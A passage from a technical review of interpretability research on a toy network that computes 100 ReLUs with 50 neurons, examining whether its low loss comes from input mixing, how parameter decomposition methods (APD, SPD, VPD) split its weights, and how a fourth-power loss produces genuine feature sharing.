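In the original architecture, the embedding produces the mixing as a by-product, so removing it means changing the network. Bhagat and colleagues instead trained the equivalent plain network on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, which let them choose M freely and keep everything else the same. They trained only the encoder and decoder, with the original batch size and learning rate. Every network received 10,000 batches containing at least one active feature, so that extremely sparse inputs did not reduce the number of useful training steps.

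They compared four kinds of M:

- The embedding-derived matrix is the original model's own M.
- In the random matrix, every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The symmetric random matrix has random entries on one side of the diagonal and their mirror image on the other. Feature 17 then affects output 58 exactly as much as feature 58 affects output 17.
- With the zero matrix, the neurons only have to compute the ReLUs.

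The embedding-derived matrix reproduced the original results. Networks with a random matrix also beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs, though by a smaller margin. With a symmetric random matrix, the loss was almost identical to the original.

These results show that any fixed mixing of about the right size gives an advantage, so the network does not depend on some special structure in random embeddings. Symmetry accounts for most of the difference between an arbitrary matrix and the original one. This fits the earlier estimate, in which only the symmetric part of M lowers the loss in proportion to its size.

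A small gap remained between the symmetric random matrix and the embedding-derived one. According to the online version, one cause is the diagonal, which is zero in the embedding-derived matrix because every embedding direction has length 1. Setting the random matrix's diagonal to zero almost closed the gap on sparse inputs but slightly raised the loss on dense ones. The other difference is that the entries of the original M are not independent, since they all come from one embedding.

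The researchers scaled each random matrix to give the lowest loss. To find this scale, they sometimes trained a scale factor for M together with the weights, so gradient descent could change the target as well as the network. The factor settled close to the amount of mixing in the original model. It would have shrunk to zero if mixing only made the task harder.

With the mixing matrix set to zero, the networks never beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs. If the original network's low loss came from a clever way of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, the advantage should have survived, because the task still requires computing those ReLUs. This result alone does not rule out that a good shared solution exists for the clean task but training needs some mixing to find it.

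### Whether mixing only helps training

According to Bhagat and colleagues, the original researchers, Braun and colleagues, supposed that training needed the noisy residual stream but that the noise was not the source of the low loss. The general idea has precedents, since noise during training can help a network get out of a poor solution. Two experiments test this explanation.

In the first experiment, they trained a separate network for each of many sizes of M, from 0 to 0.08. For small sizes, the loss fell almost linearly as the mixing grew. It was lowest near 0.03, then rose again. The near-linear fall is what we would expect if the network were exploiting the mixing itself. If the mixing only helped training find a good solution, the loss would probably have dropped to that solution's level once there was enough mixing, and more mixing would not have lowered it further.

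Shi and colleagues object that the curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. Runs that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights, can end at different losses. This variation is unlikely to explain the curve's overall shape, a smooth descent from 0.083 to about 0.06, because each point is a separately trained network and neighbouring points act as rough repeats of one another. The objection matters more for fine comparisons, such as the exact position of the minimum or the small gap between the symmetric and embedding-derived matrices.

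In the second experiment, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing until it reached the usual low loss, then continued training it on the clean target, with M set to zero. If the mixing had only helped the network find a good way of computing the ReLUs, the network could have kept that solution, which would already have been in its weights. Instead, the loss rose to the naive baseline or above it as soon as the target changed, and further training did not restore the advantage.

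The loss formula for one active feature can be used to estimate the jump. Suppose the network has learned the best 50 directions for mixing of the original size, and its encoder has no negative entries. When the target switches to the clean one, the corrections it has learned become errors, and its loss per feature is about 0.09. That is slightly worse than the loss of a network that ignores half of the 100 functions, although before the switch the network appeared to compute all of them unusually well.

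The limit for 50 neurons makes the end of this experiment unsurprising, but the experiment does not depend on the mathematical argument for that limit.

### Sparse and dense inputs

Bhagat and colleagues also trained networks at many feature probabilities and tested each one at all the other probabilities. They found the two kinds of network described earlier, one for sparse inputs and one for dense inputs.

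Training at p up to about 0.05 produces the sparse kind, which is the compressed computation solution. Training on samples with exactly one active feature gives very similar behaviour to training at p = 0.01 or below. The advantage on sparse inputs therefore can't depend on any special handling of features that are active together.

This solution gets worse on dense inputs because positive and negative features that share a neuron cancel each other's signals. Cancellation is uncommon at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.5, with about 50 active features, it happens in almost every neuron that serves several features.

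The dense kind of solution appears above about p = 0.2 and gives one neuron to each of half the features. Its loss per feature is constant and close to the naive baseline on sparse inputs, and lower on dense inputs.

Braun and colleagues measured each network at its own training probability. Plotted with the other curves, their measurements follow the compressed computation curves at the sparse end and then cross over to the dense ones. Each kind of network beats the naive baseline in its own range, so the loss per feature looked good almost everywhere. The measurements came from two solutions that each depend on sparsity, although together they looked like one solution that was indifferent to it.

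Superposition and the mixing explanation both predict this dependence on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern for storage, with shared neurons for sparse inputs and dedicated neurons for dense ones. But a network that uses its shared neurons to reproduce the mixing also does worse when many features are active at once. The two explanations make different predictions for networks trained without mixing, where the sparse advantage disappears.

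### Why dense networks beat the baseline

The gain on dense inputs also appears without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues attribute it to the constant offset mentioned earlier, which lets a network output the average value of the functions it does not compute.

Their networks have no biases, so they can't output a constant directly, but they can approximate one by adding up the values of all 50 neurons and writing a small positive multiple of the sum to every ignored output. If all features are always active (p = 1), the sum averages about 12.5 and typically varies by about 2.3 around that. Multiplying it by 0.019 gives an average of 0.24 with a variation of 0.04, close to the ideal constant of 0.25.

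The trick of using the summed signal from the 50 features with their own neurons as a constant fails on sparse inputs. At p = 0.01, these features produce no signal in most samples and one signal in most of the others, so the sum has a mean of 0.125 but a standard deviation of 0.29.

The researchers tested the idea by building such a network by hand and searching for the best multiple at each feature probability. On clean targets, the hand-built networks matched or beat the trained ones across the dense range. The best multiple and the resulting loss can also be calculated. Let S be the sum of the 50 neurons' values and w the multiple. The average of S is 12.5p, and the average of S² is about 8.33p + 153p². The error is smallest at

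w = (p/4) · 12.5p / (8.33p + 153p²)

which gives the following losses, to be compared with 0.0833 for the naive baseline.

| Feature probability (p) | Best multiple (w) | Loss per feature | Gain over the naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0833 | less than 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.081 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.078 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 36% |

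The online version reports that no offset beats the naive baseline at p = 0.1 or below. Strictly, a small enough offset always helps a little, but at p = 0.02 the gain is only 0.2%, which would be hard to see on a plot. The offset therefore cannot account for the original model's 28% gain.

The calculation also explains why a dense network's loss per feature is constant on sparse inputs. With w fixed at 0.019, an active feature that has its own neuron adds a small error to each of the 50 ignored outputs. This raises the loss per feature to about 0.085, however rare the features become.

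A reader asked in the comments why the loss at p = 1 isn't zero, given that every feature is always on. The reply was that the features still take arbitrary values between −1 and 1. The network must therefore still compute each ReLU from its input, and the constant guess doesn't depend on the input. An offset improves the score without computing any additional function, which is why Bhagat and colleagues call this regime "less interesting". They tested the hand-built version only on clean targets, but expected that someone could extend it to targets with mixing.

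The offset is still useful as a stricter baseline. A network that beats 0.0833 on moderately dense inputs may only have learned a good guess, and comparing it with the naive solution plus an offset rules out that explanation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later used the offset this way.

### The directions the neurons use

The experiments so far measure only the network's loss, but its weights give more direct evidence about what the neurons do with M.

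Each neuron reads one direction in the space of 100 inputs, a row of the encoder, and writes one direction in the space of 100 outputs, a column of the decoder. Bhagat and colleagues compared these directions with the eigenvectors of M, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The neurons' directions overlapped clearly with the top 50 eigenvectors, which are roughly those with positive eigenvalues, and hardly at all with the bottom 50. The pattern was slightly clearer with the singular vectors of I + M, the matrix the neurons have to reproduce for positive inputs.

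They also passed each eigenvector through the encoder and decoder without the ReLU and measured whether it came out pointing the same way. About the top 50 did, but the match dropped sharply after that. The eigenvalues of M decline smoothly, so the drop doesn't come from M.

A break near 50 was unavoidable with 50 neurons. The informative result is that the network keeps the directions that are best according to the loss calculation.

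Although the network's task is to compute ReLUs, leaving out the ReLU changes almost nothing for a single positive input, because the encoder weights are mostly non-negative and the neurons the input reaches are all active. It makes sense for the encoder to have few negative weights, since a negative weight makes a neuron fire when its feature is negative, and the ReLU part of the target is then zero.

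The researchers also plotted each entry of M against the same entry of W_out · W_in, the product of the decoder and encoder. The two were strongly correlated, and the diagonal entries of the product were higher by a constant, which the network needs to pass each feature to its own output. The size of the constant and the slope of the correlation changed with the scale of the mixing, but how they changed is not clear, according to the online version.

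Suppose M is symmetric with entries of typical size s, and let r = 10s. With the best possible choice of directions, the off-diagonal entries of the product should be about (0.5 + 0.42/r) times those of M, on average. This factor shrinks as the mixing grows, from 4.7 at s = 0.01 to 1.9 at s = 0.03, while the constant on the diagonal rises slowly from 0.5. At s = 0.03 the off-diagonal correlation would be about 0.9.

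The factor can be well above 1 because mixing affects the product in two ways. The network reproduces part of M, which adds a term of the same size as M. M also determines which 50 directions the network keeps at full strength, even when M is very small. The estimate assumes that a non-negative encoder can reach the best 50 directions, which may not be quite true. The estimate also doesn't explain why the diagonal entries in the plot seem to follow M with a steeper slope than the rest.

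### A network built from the mixing matrix alone

If the trained network mostly reproduces mixing, it should be possible to build a network from M, without training on any samples, that beats the naive baseline. Bhagat and colleagues built such a network using semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, the method mentioned earlier for finding a non-negative encoder.

It approximates a 100 × 100 matrix by the product of a 100 × 50 matrix F with entries of either sign and a 50 × 100 matrix G with no negative entries. F becomes the decoder and G the encoder. The workshop paper gives the approximated matrix as M, while the online version gives it as M plus the identity I. The second makes more sense for this task because the identity represents the ReLU part of the target. When one positive feature is active, the output is the matching column of FG, which is close to the column of I + M that the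 target requires. A negative feature activates no neurons, so its mixing goes uncorrected, as in the earlier estimate.

The hand-built network beat the naive baseline over a range of mixing sizes, and its loss fell and then rose much as the trained networks' loss did. This shows that a network can beat the naive loss of 0.0833 by approximating a known matrix well, without any special method for computing in superposition. The sparsity of the inputs matters only through the assumption that features are mostly active alone.

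The factorisation does not show that the trained network works the same way. The factorised network had a higher loss than the trained one and beat the baseline over a narrower range of mixing sizes. Its weights were less sparse than the trained weights, which have a small number of large entries, and their relationship to M looked completely different from that of the trained weights. The online version's list of contributions calls the factorised network's loss "qualitatively and quantitatively similar" to the trained model's, which is a stronger claim than its results support. The workshop paper claims only that the qualitative pattern matches.

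There are at least two plausible reasons for the gap. First, the factorisation does not account for negative inputs, whereas training can add a few negative encoder weights that correct some of the mixing on those inputs. Second, it does not account for samples with several active features. Many pairs of F and G have nearly the same product, and training would favour those in which features share few neurons and so rarely interfere with one another, which could be why the trained weights are sparser. Nobody has tested either explanation.

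### What remains unexplained

Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network. They can explain the source of its advantage and the directions its neurons use, but not the individual weights or the last part of the loss. They suggest studying how the solution relates to the eigenvectors of M and how it changes with different kinds of M.

The online version reports that the loss depends on the rank of M, the number of independent directions in which it mixes inputs, but leaves open why reducing the rank sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it. The loss formula for one active feature suggests an explanation. Negative eigenvalues lower the loss because they shrink the part of the target that the network has to give up. Positive eigenvalues mostly raise it because they bring no benefit on positive inputs and go uncorrected on negative ones. Reducing the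 rank should therefore lower the loss if it mainly removes positive eigenvalues, and raise it if it mainly removes negative ones. Training on matrices with either the positive or the negative eigenvalues removed could test this with little compute.

The "probably" in the title fits the evidence. The experiments leave little doubt that the low loss comes from the mixing. They show less clearly whether the network computes in superposition in some weaker sense, since it does use shared neurons to approximate all 100 functions. That depends on how much error one tolerates. On clean targets, the network's weights have a higher average error than the naive solution, so a standard loose enough to count this network would also count networks that do no better than leaving out half the functions.

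No one commenting on the online version seriously challenged the experiments. Most commenters tried to explain the result, and Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original researchers, proposed changing the task or the loss. The code is public and includes notebooks that reproduce the plots for each group of results, so repeating the runs with several seeds would take little work.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later trained a network without mixing, and it also learned the naive solution. They measured how unevenly its errors were spread across the 100 features using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient is exactly 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. Their network's value was 0.999, and the coefficient varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds. This answers the objection about single runs for the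 case without mixing, but the check is not independent because Heimersheim worked on both studies. The curves for different amounts of mixing still come only from the original runs.

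## What parameter decomposition found in the model

A parameter decomposition tries to reproduce whatever the trained network does, including its errors. The method that Braun and colleagues tested on their 50-neuron network can therefore work even though the network's low loss comes from mixing. It is less clear what the method's success shows about the network.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

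The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats the weights as one long list of numbers. Here the list holds the 100,000 entries of W_in and W_out, because Braun and colleagues left the embedding alone. The goal is a set of components, lists of the same length, that meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the trained weights.
- Minimality: a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
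- Simplicity: each component consists of matrices of low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads one direction and writes one direction.

Without the simplicity condition, the whole network would pass as a single component.

The components start out random, and each training step has five parts:

1. Add up all the components and measure how far the sum is from the trained weights.
2. Run the network on a batch of inputs and estimate how much each component contributes to the outputs. This estimate is the component's attribution.
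3. Keep the components with the largest attributions and drop the rest. Braun and colleagues kept an average of 1.28 per input.
4. Run the network again with only the kept components, and measure how far its outputs and neuron values are from the original network's.
5. Penalise the singular values of the kept components' matrices, which pushes them towards low rank.

Gradient descent then adjusts the components to reduce the total. The attribution of component P_c on input x is

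A_c(x) = √( mean over outputs o of (g_o(x) · P_c)² )

where g_o(x) is the gradient of output o, the rate at which that output changes with each weight. The dot product estimates how much the output would change if the component disappeared. The estimate is linear, so it can be badly wrong when removing a component would switch neurons on or off.

These steps can still produce a useless decomposition. For example, 99 components could be small networks that imitate the original on different inputs through unrelated mechanisms, and the hundredth could be whatever makes the sum exact. One component would then be enough for any input. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that ablating any combination of inactive components (removing them wholly or partly) leaves the output unchanged. Checking every combination would take too much computation, so they trained with attributions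 and tested some combinations afterwards.

### One component for each function

Braun and colleagues trained 130 components because some "die" during training, after which no input activates them. They found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each one used the same neurons that the original network uses for that function. They expected the match to be imperfect because the original weights also contain interference from other features, which a single component should leave out.

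The components were also somewhat too small. Braun and colleagues attribute much of this shrinkage to the number of components kept. They kept an average of 1.28 per input, although only one feature is active per input on average, so that a batch would almost never have more active features than kept components. Such a shortage would reward components for serving two functions. But the surplus of about 28% let training spread some functions over several components. Keeping only 1 per input reduced this spreading but left more components that fully served two functions.

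The value of 1.28 may have been higher than necessary. The paper explains it using batches of 256 inputs, in which the number of active features averages 256 with a standard deviation of about 16, so 1.28 leaves a margin of 4.5 standard deviations. But the paper's list of settings gives a batch size of 2,048. The standard deviation is then about 45, and 1.10 would leave the same margin with about a third of the surplus.

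Braun and colleagues tested the components by ablating a random half of them. In "scrubbed" runs they spared the components for the active features, and in "anti-scrubbed" runs they ablated those components too. With only feature 42 active, scrubbing barely changed the shape of the output. On the training distribution, scrubbing raised the error only a little and anti-scrubbing raised it a lot.

Both sets of errors had two peaks, however, because the components had mostly specialised but some partly served a second function. The error was high when a scrubbed run removed such a component while its second feature was active, and lower than usual when an anti-scrubbed run happened to keep one.

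For the version with two layers of 25 neurons, Braun and colleagues started with 200 components and got similar results, with components that spanned both layers, but more of them served two functions. Restricting each component to rank one in every layer almost eliminated this problem, because a rank-one matrix can't fully serve two functions that use different neurons. Apollo Research, where they worked, noted in its summary that the results took a lot of tuning and still showed some mixing of mechanisms.

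### Stochastic parameter decomposition

The next method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used the ablation test as its training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues credit Heimersheim with suggesting that they train on this quantity, which they had previously used only as a check.

In SPD, the pieces are rank-one matrices from the start, and each belongs to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues call them subcomponents, since a mechanism may consist of several. A small extra network for each subcomponent estimates its causal importance on the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 has to stay as it is, while any part of one with a g of 0 can be removed without changing the output.

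During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its estimated importance g and 1, runs the network with the altered weights, and penalizes differences between its output and the original network's. If a subcomponent matters but its estimated importance is too low, the random numbers will often shrink it and the error will rise. Another penalty pushes the estimated importances towards 0.

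SPD needs no gradient estimates, no fixed number of kept components and no penalty on singular values, which had contributed to the shrinkage. It also uses far less memory. Each APD component for this network has 100,000 entries, so 130 components have 13 million. Each SPD subcomponent has 1,050 entries, so 100 for each of the two matrices have 210,000 in total.

| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces at the start | 130 components, each covering both matrices | 100 rank-one subcomponents per matrix |
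| Input weights (W_in) | One piece per feature, some serving a second feature | One piece per feature |
| Output weights (W_out) | About one piece per feature | 50 pieces that act together as one |

APD and SPD gave similar results for the input weights, though SPD's were cleaner, with contributions that almost exactly matched the original network's. Their results for the output weights differed. On an input with one active feature, many of SPD's 50 output subcomponents were active at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as a single component of rank 50. They consider APD's split of the output weights incorrect and blame a poor choice for the number of kept components.

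The SPD run on the one-layer network started with exactly 100 subcomponents for the input weights, so it could not have produced more. The deeper networks give better evidence for the number of input mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues started with 400 subcomponents per matrix for two layers and 500 for three, and ended with 100 and 102 input mechanisms, matching the number of features in each network. However, these results varied with the random seed, and the two-layer subcomponents were slightly too strong for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

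The strength of the importance penalty also affects the result. When it was too weak, several input subcomponents served the same feature. A penalty that was too strong made SPD split the output weights into roughly one piece per feature, as APD had done. With that split, the importances fell well below 1 and the error rose, which is a reason to reject it even without knowing the right answer.

### Why the two matrices split differently

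W_in reads from a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, where the 100 feature directions are linearly independent. For each feature there is therefore a direction that responds to it and to none of the others. If c_i is the list of 50 neuron inputs that feature i produces when it equals 1, then

W_in · W_E · x = c_1·x_1 + c_2·x_2 + … + c_100·x_100

Each term is a rank-one piece that contributes exactly zero when its feature is zero, so ablating any combination of the pieces for inactive features does not change the output.

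W_out takes 50 neuron values as input, and 100 patterns of 50 values can't be linearly independent, so a piece that responds to one feature's pattern will usually respond to others too. Let h_i be the pattern of neuron values for feature i, and suppose 100 rank-one pieces of the form (W_out·h_i)·v_iᵀ add up to W_out. If W_out has rank 50, the sum of all h_i·v_iᵀ must be the 50 × 50 identity matrix, whose trace (the sum of its diagonal) is 50. The trace is also the sum of all v_i·h_i, each of which is the fraction of a feature's output that its own piece supplies. On average, a piece supplies only half of its feature's output. The rest has to come from the pieces of inactive features, so one can't freely ablate them.

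This supports SPD's result over APD's. APD could avoid the limit because it allowed higher-rank components and did not train on random ablations.

Splitting W_out by neuron would also satisfy the ablation condition, because the output weights of an inactive neuron have no effect. If each feature drives only a few neurons, this split would need fewer active pieces per input than one component of rank 50. It isn't clear why SPD did not produce this split. Perhaps most features cause at least slight activity in most neurons, or perhaps the penalty was too weak to favour the sparser split.

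### What 100 components can show

The sum of 100 terms above holds algebraically for any encoder, whatever the network computes, so splitting the input weights into one piece per feature can't show that the layer computes 100 functions.

Results on a simpler network, Elhage and colleagues' storage model with five features in two dimensions, confirm this. Both methods split its first matrix into five pieces, one for each feature, even though that matrix only compresses the inputs, without a nonlinearity. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix between compression and recovery, SPD split the identity into only two pieces, and nearly every input needed both.

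The same algebra predicts how many pieces SPD should find in the input weights of three networks from the earlier calculations, all with 50 neurons and no mixing:

| Network | Loss per feature | Expected input pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each of 50 features | 0.0833 | 50 |
| Two features on each neuron | 0.0833 | 50, each serving two features |
| Five neurons for each of 100 features | 0.0833 | 100 |

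When two features use the same single neuron, their pieces add up to another rank-one matrix, and merging them lowers the importance penalty whenever both features are active. Networks that compute ReLUs equally well can therefore decompose into either 50 or 100 pieces. Running SPD on these three networks would take little compute and serve as a control experiment.

The count of 100 rules out the naive solution for the trained network and agrees with the earlier evidence from the weights. So the decomposition is right about how the features enter the layer, and 100 is wrong only as a count of the functions the network computes.

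A decomposition of this kind also would not have revealed the mixing. When feature 17 is active, the neurons supply part of its ReLU and correct its leakage into the other outputs. Both happen on the same inputs, so a method that groups weights by the inputs that need them puts both functions into one component. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* separated the two functions by changing the training target.

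That paper describes the network using the 50 directions that the mixing matrix favours. There are half as many directions as features, but a single active feature generally has some overlap with all 50, so an input with one active feature takes about 50 pieces to describe, compared with one in the feature description. Minimality therefore favours the feature description, even though the 50 directions explain the low loss better. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about whether networks have a true decomposition or researchers simply prefer the shortest explanation.

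### Whether the dispute spoils the test

In an online discussion of SPD, a critic argued that the 50-neuron network was a poor demonstration of the method. According to the critic, W_in is easy to split because it reads features that barely interfere in 1,000 dimensions. The critic considered W_out the interesting matrix, because it has to carry information about 100 features out of 50 neurons, and SPD did not split it. The critic added that the network doesn't compute in superposition, although SPD is meant for networks that do. The network's embedding is also fixed, so training can't arrange the interference as it can in real networks.

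One of SPD's developers agreed that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped", but defended the result for W_out. Reading each result out of shared neurons separately is very noisy, so a network that computes in superposition will often perform best when W_out acts as one linear map. The developer had made the same mistake as the critic until Linda Linsefors pointed it out. The trace calculation supports this defence, but it applies to any network that passes 100 features through 50 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their results seem to fit a forthcoming theory of computation in superposition, but for the output weights this fit is weak evidence that the theory describes the network.

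Part of the disagreement was about what "superposition" means. The critic had first used the word in a looser sense, and after rereading *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* asked readers to replace the word with "compressed computation" throughout. The network clearly shows superposition in the looser sense. Whether it does in the stricter sense depends on the size of its errors, which neither decomposition measures, because both methods compare their outputs with the trained network's outputs and not with those of the correct ReLUs.

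Despite the dispute, the network is still a fair test of whether a method can separate 100 overlapping input routes, which neither a neuron-by-neuron description nor a standard matrix factorisation with at most 50 parts could do. But success on this test doesn't show that a method works on computation in superposition.

The correct decomposition of this network was never fully known. Braun and colleagues listed the network among their settings with known "ground truth mechanisms" and reported that APD had recovered them, with the output weights split into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues also reported recovering the mechanisms, but with the output weights in one piece, and admitted that they had originally been unsure which was right.

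In his interview with Sharkey, Filan raised the broader worry that the toy experiments were mostly about how networks represent features and too little about the steps of a computation. Sharkey shared this concern and suggested a model with an identity or a rotation in the middle. SPD's storage model with an identity matrix is such a test.

### Adversarial and targeted decomposition

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) later adapted SPD to transformers, the architecture behind language models. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer and applied the method to GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model.

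*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. SPD tries random ablations, which may miss the few combinations that break the output. VPD also uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination. According to the paper, no earlier application of SPD had measured the error under such worst-case ablations.

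That gap probably matters little for the 50-neuron network, because its inactive input pieces don't affect the output, and an output component that is always active is never ablated.

VPD also penalises subcomponents for being active often, because independent mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix and so be mistaken for one mechanism. In the network with two features on each neuron, for example, this penalty could raise the expected number of input pieces from 50 to 100 without changing what the network computes.

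The developers wrote in a post announcing the work that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". However, two full decompositions of the language model from different random seeds matched only loosely, so the components may not be unique. The average cosine similarity between best-matching components was about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure comes from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), which proposed decomposing only the weights needed for chosen inputs. One catch-all component absorbs everything else. On the chosen inputs, the method adversarially ablates the catch-all component, so the small components have to reproduce the output without it. On all other inputs, it stays in place.

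A full decomposition of the original 50-neuron network gave 100 input mechanisms, and a decomposition targeted at features 5, 10 and 15 gave exactly three. The targeted run needed as few as 5 subcomponents per matrix instead of at least 100, and about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. This is good evidence that targeting saves computation without changing the result. The paper describes the result as recovering ground truth, but it reports only the input weights, which are the easy part to recover.

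Their language-model experiments are a harder test. In a 12-layer model, they found pieces specific to completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions of two such pieces made the model complete each line with the other abbreviation and barely changed its completions of other text. The decomposition was not trained to make this swap work, so the result is stronger evidence than a low reconstruction error. However, when Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with backup mechanisms for its task, the decomposition missed many of them because the output was correct without them.

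No one seems to have published a decomposition of the network trained with a fourth-power loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in July 2026 that they "can and will" use the network to test APD, SPD and other interpretability methods. Finding 100 input components would show little, since the algebra predicts that number for any encoder whose features all use different combinations of neurons. It would be more useful to check whether each component uses the neurons that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim already identified for its feature, and whether the output weights split by neuron or remain a single component.

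## Training the network with a fourth-power loss

In a comment on the mixing experiments, Lucius Bushnaq wrote that they made him think training was unlikely to produce computation in superposition in this kind of setup. Networks that share neurons do many things at low precision and mainly keep their worst errors small. Squared error on 100 continuous outputs is a poor fit for that because it measures how close every output is to its exact value. Bushnaq suggested a task with more discrete labels, a loss that penalizes outlying errors more, or a computation with several steps, in which later steps depend on many rough intermediate results.

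Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim followed the suggestion about the loss and trained a network to minimise the fourth power of the errors instead of their square.

### Changing the exponent

They used the plain one-layer network at p = 0.02, without biases or a residual connection, so there is no mixing to exploit. The L4 loss is the average of (ŷ_i − y_i)⁴ over samples and outputs.

The fourth-power loss gives large errors more weight relative to small ones than squared error does. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. A network that ignores half its functions makes a large error whenever one of the corresponding features is positive, so the L4 loss should push training away from that solution.

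Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with loss exponents 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, using 100,000 batches of 8,192 samples. The coefficient of variation of the features' errors was 0.999 for the naive solution at exponent 2 and between 0.028 and 0.046 at every higher exponent. The difference is therefore not specific to exponent 4, and longer training can't explain it, because the squared-error network trained for just as long.

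An even spread of errors is not enough to show superposition. A network that always answers zero has equal errors on all 100 features, and so does one that puts two features on each neuron. The comparison of losses is stronger evidence:

| Network | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained with the L4 loss | 1 |
| Two features on each neuron (calculated, one active feature) | about 7 |
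| One neuron for each of 50 features, plus a constant offset | about 26 |
| One neuron for each of 50 features | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The second row follows from the earlier result that pairing features cuts the naive solution's fourth-power loss to a quarter, and is not in the paper. The random network is no better than one that always outputs zero, which would have exactly twice the naive loss.

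The offset lowers the loss by 7% here, compared with only 0.2% under squared error at the same sparsity. L4 penalizes large errors so heavily that reducing them outweighs adding a small constant error to every sample. A network with real biases could use a better offset than these networks can imitate. By a similar calculation, that would cut the naive loss by about 37%, leaving it still about 18 times the trained network's loss.

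### Why exponents above 2 favour sharing

The following calculation is not from the paper either. Suppose one feature is active with value 1, and the network gives c as that feature's own output. The limit on 50 neurons implies that the squared interference in the other 99 outputs adds up to at least c² on average. If the network keeps it to this minimum and spreads it evenly, each of the 99 outputs is wrong by c/√99, or about a tenth of c. The fourth powers of all the errors then add up to

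(1 − c)⁴ + 99 · (c/√99)⁴ = (1 − c)⁴ + c⁴/99

This is smallest when (1 − c)³ = c³/99, which gives c ≈ 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim switched on one feature at a time and measured an average slope of 0.81 for positive inputs, with almost no variation between features.

With squares instead of fourth powers, the sum is (1 − c)² + c². This is smallest at c = ½, where it ties with the naive solution, as we found earlier. The table compares several networks by both measures.

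| Network, with one active feature of value 1 | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers zero | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron for each of 50 features (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two features on each neuron | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Evenly spread interference, c = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Evenly spread interference, c = 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |
| Evenly spread interference, c = 1 | 1 | 0.010 |

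For a general exponent q, the interference term is c^q · 99^(1 − q/2). The factor 99^(1 − q/2) is 1 at q = 2 and below 1 for larger q, so spreading the interference reduces this term only when q exceeds 2. The experiments changed from one solution to the other at that same exponent. The small linear networks that stored three to five features in two dimensions also learned regular arrangements with a fourth-power loss when one feature was active at a time, whereas their arrangements had varied widely under squared error.

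The formula also predicts slopes for the other exponents: 0.68 at 2.5, 0.76 at 3, 0.86 at 6 and 0.88 at 8. The paper gives a slope only for the L4 network, so measuring the others would be an easy test of the formula.

The agreement between 0.82 and 0.81 is probably partly luck, because the formula leaves out samples with several active features. It gives a naive loss 89 times the trained network's, while the measured ratio is 28. The gap is probably due to errors adding together when several features are active. If two active features each leak 0.1 into the same output, the error there is 0.2, and the fourth-power loss is eight times the sum of the losses from each leak alone. Real codes also can't spread interference perfectly evenly.

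### The codewords

The weights of the L4 network are simple enough to describe almost completely. The 5,000 encoder entries fall into two groups. Most are slightly negative, with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The rest are large and positive, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

A feature's codeword is the set of neurons on which it has large entries. Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Features are therefore spread almost evenly across neurons, although the loss does not directly require this.

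Counting pairs of neurons suggests why codewords have about this length. Longer codewords dilute the interference from each shared neuron, but they also overlap more. If no two features share more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can appear in only one codeword. The 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs. A codeword of five neurons contains 10 pairs, so 100 features would use 1,000. Codewords of six neurons would use 1,500, so some features would have to share at least two neurons. The trained network's codewords contain roughly 1,240 pairs in total, almost exactly the number available.

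The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Replacing the trained decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raises the L4 loss by only 15%. Because the codewords overlap so little, the pseudoinverse looks much like the encoder's transpose, so the network reads each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

The pseudoinverse is the best linear readout under squared error, so it is surprising to find it, at a different scale, in a network trained on a fourth-power loss. An unscaled pseudoinverse would give an average slope of about 0.5, the best value under squared error. To reach 0.81, the network has to multiply the pseudoinverse by about 1.6.

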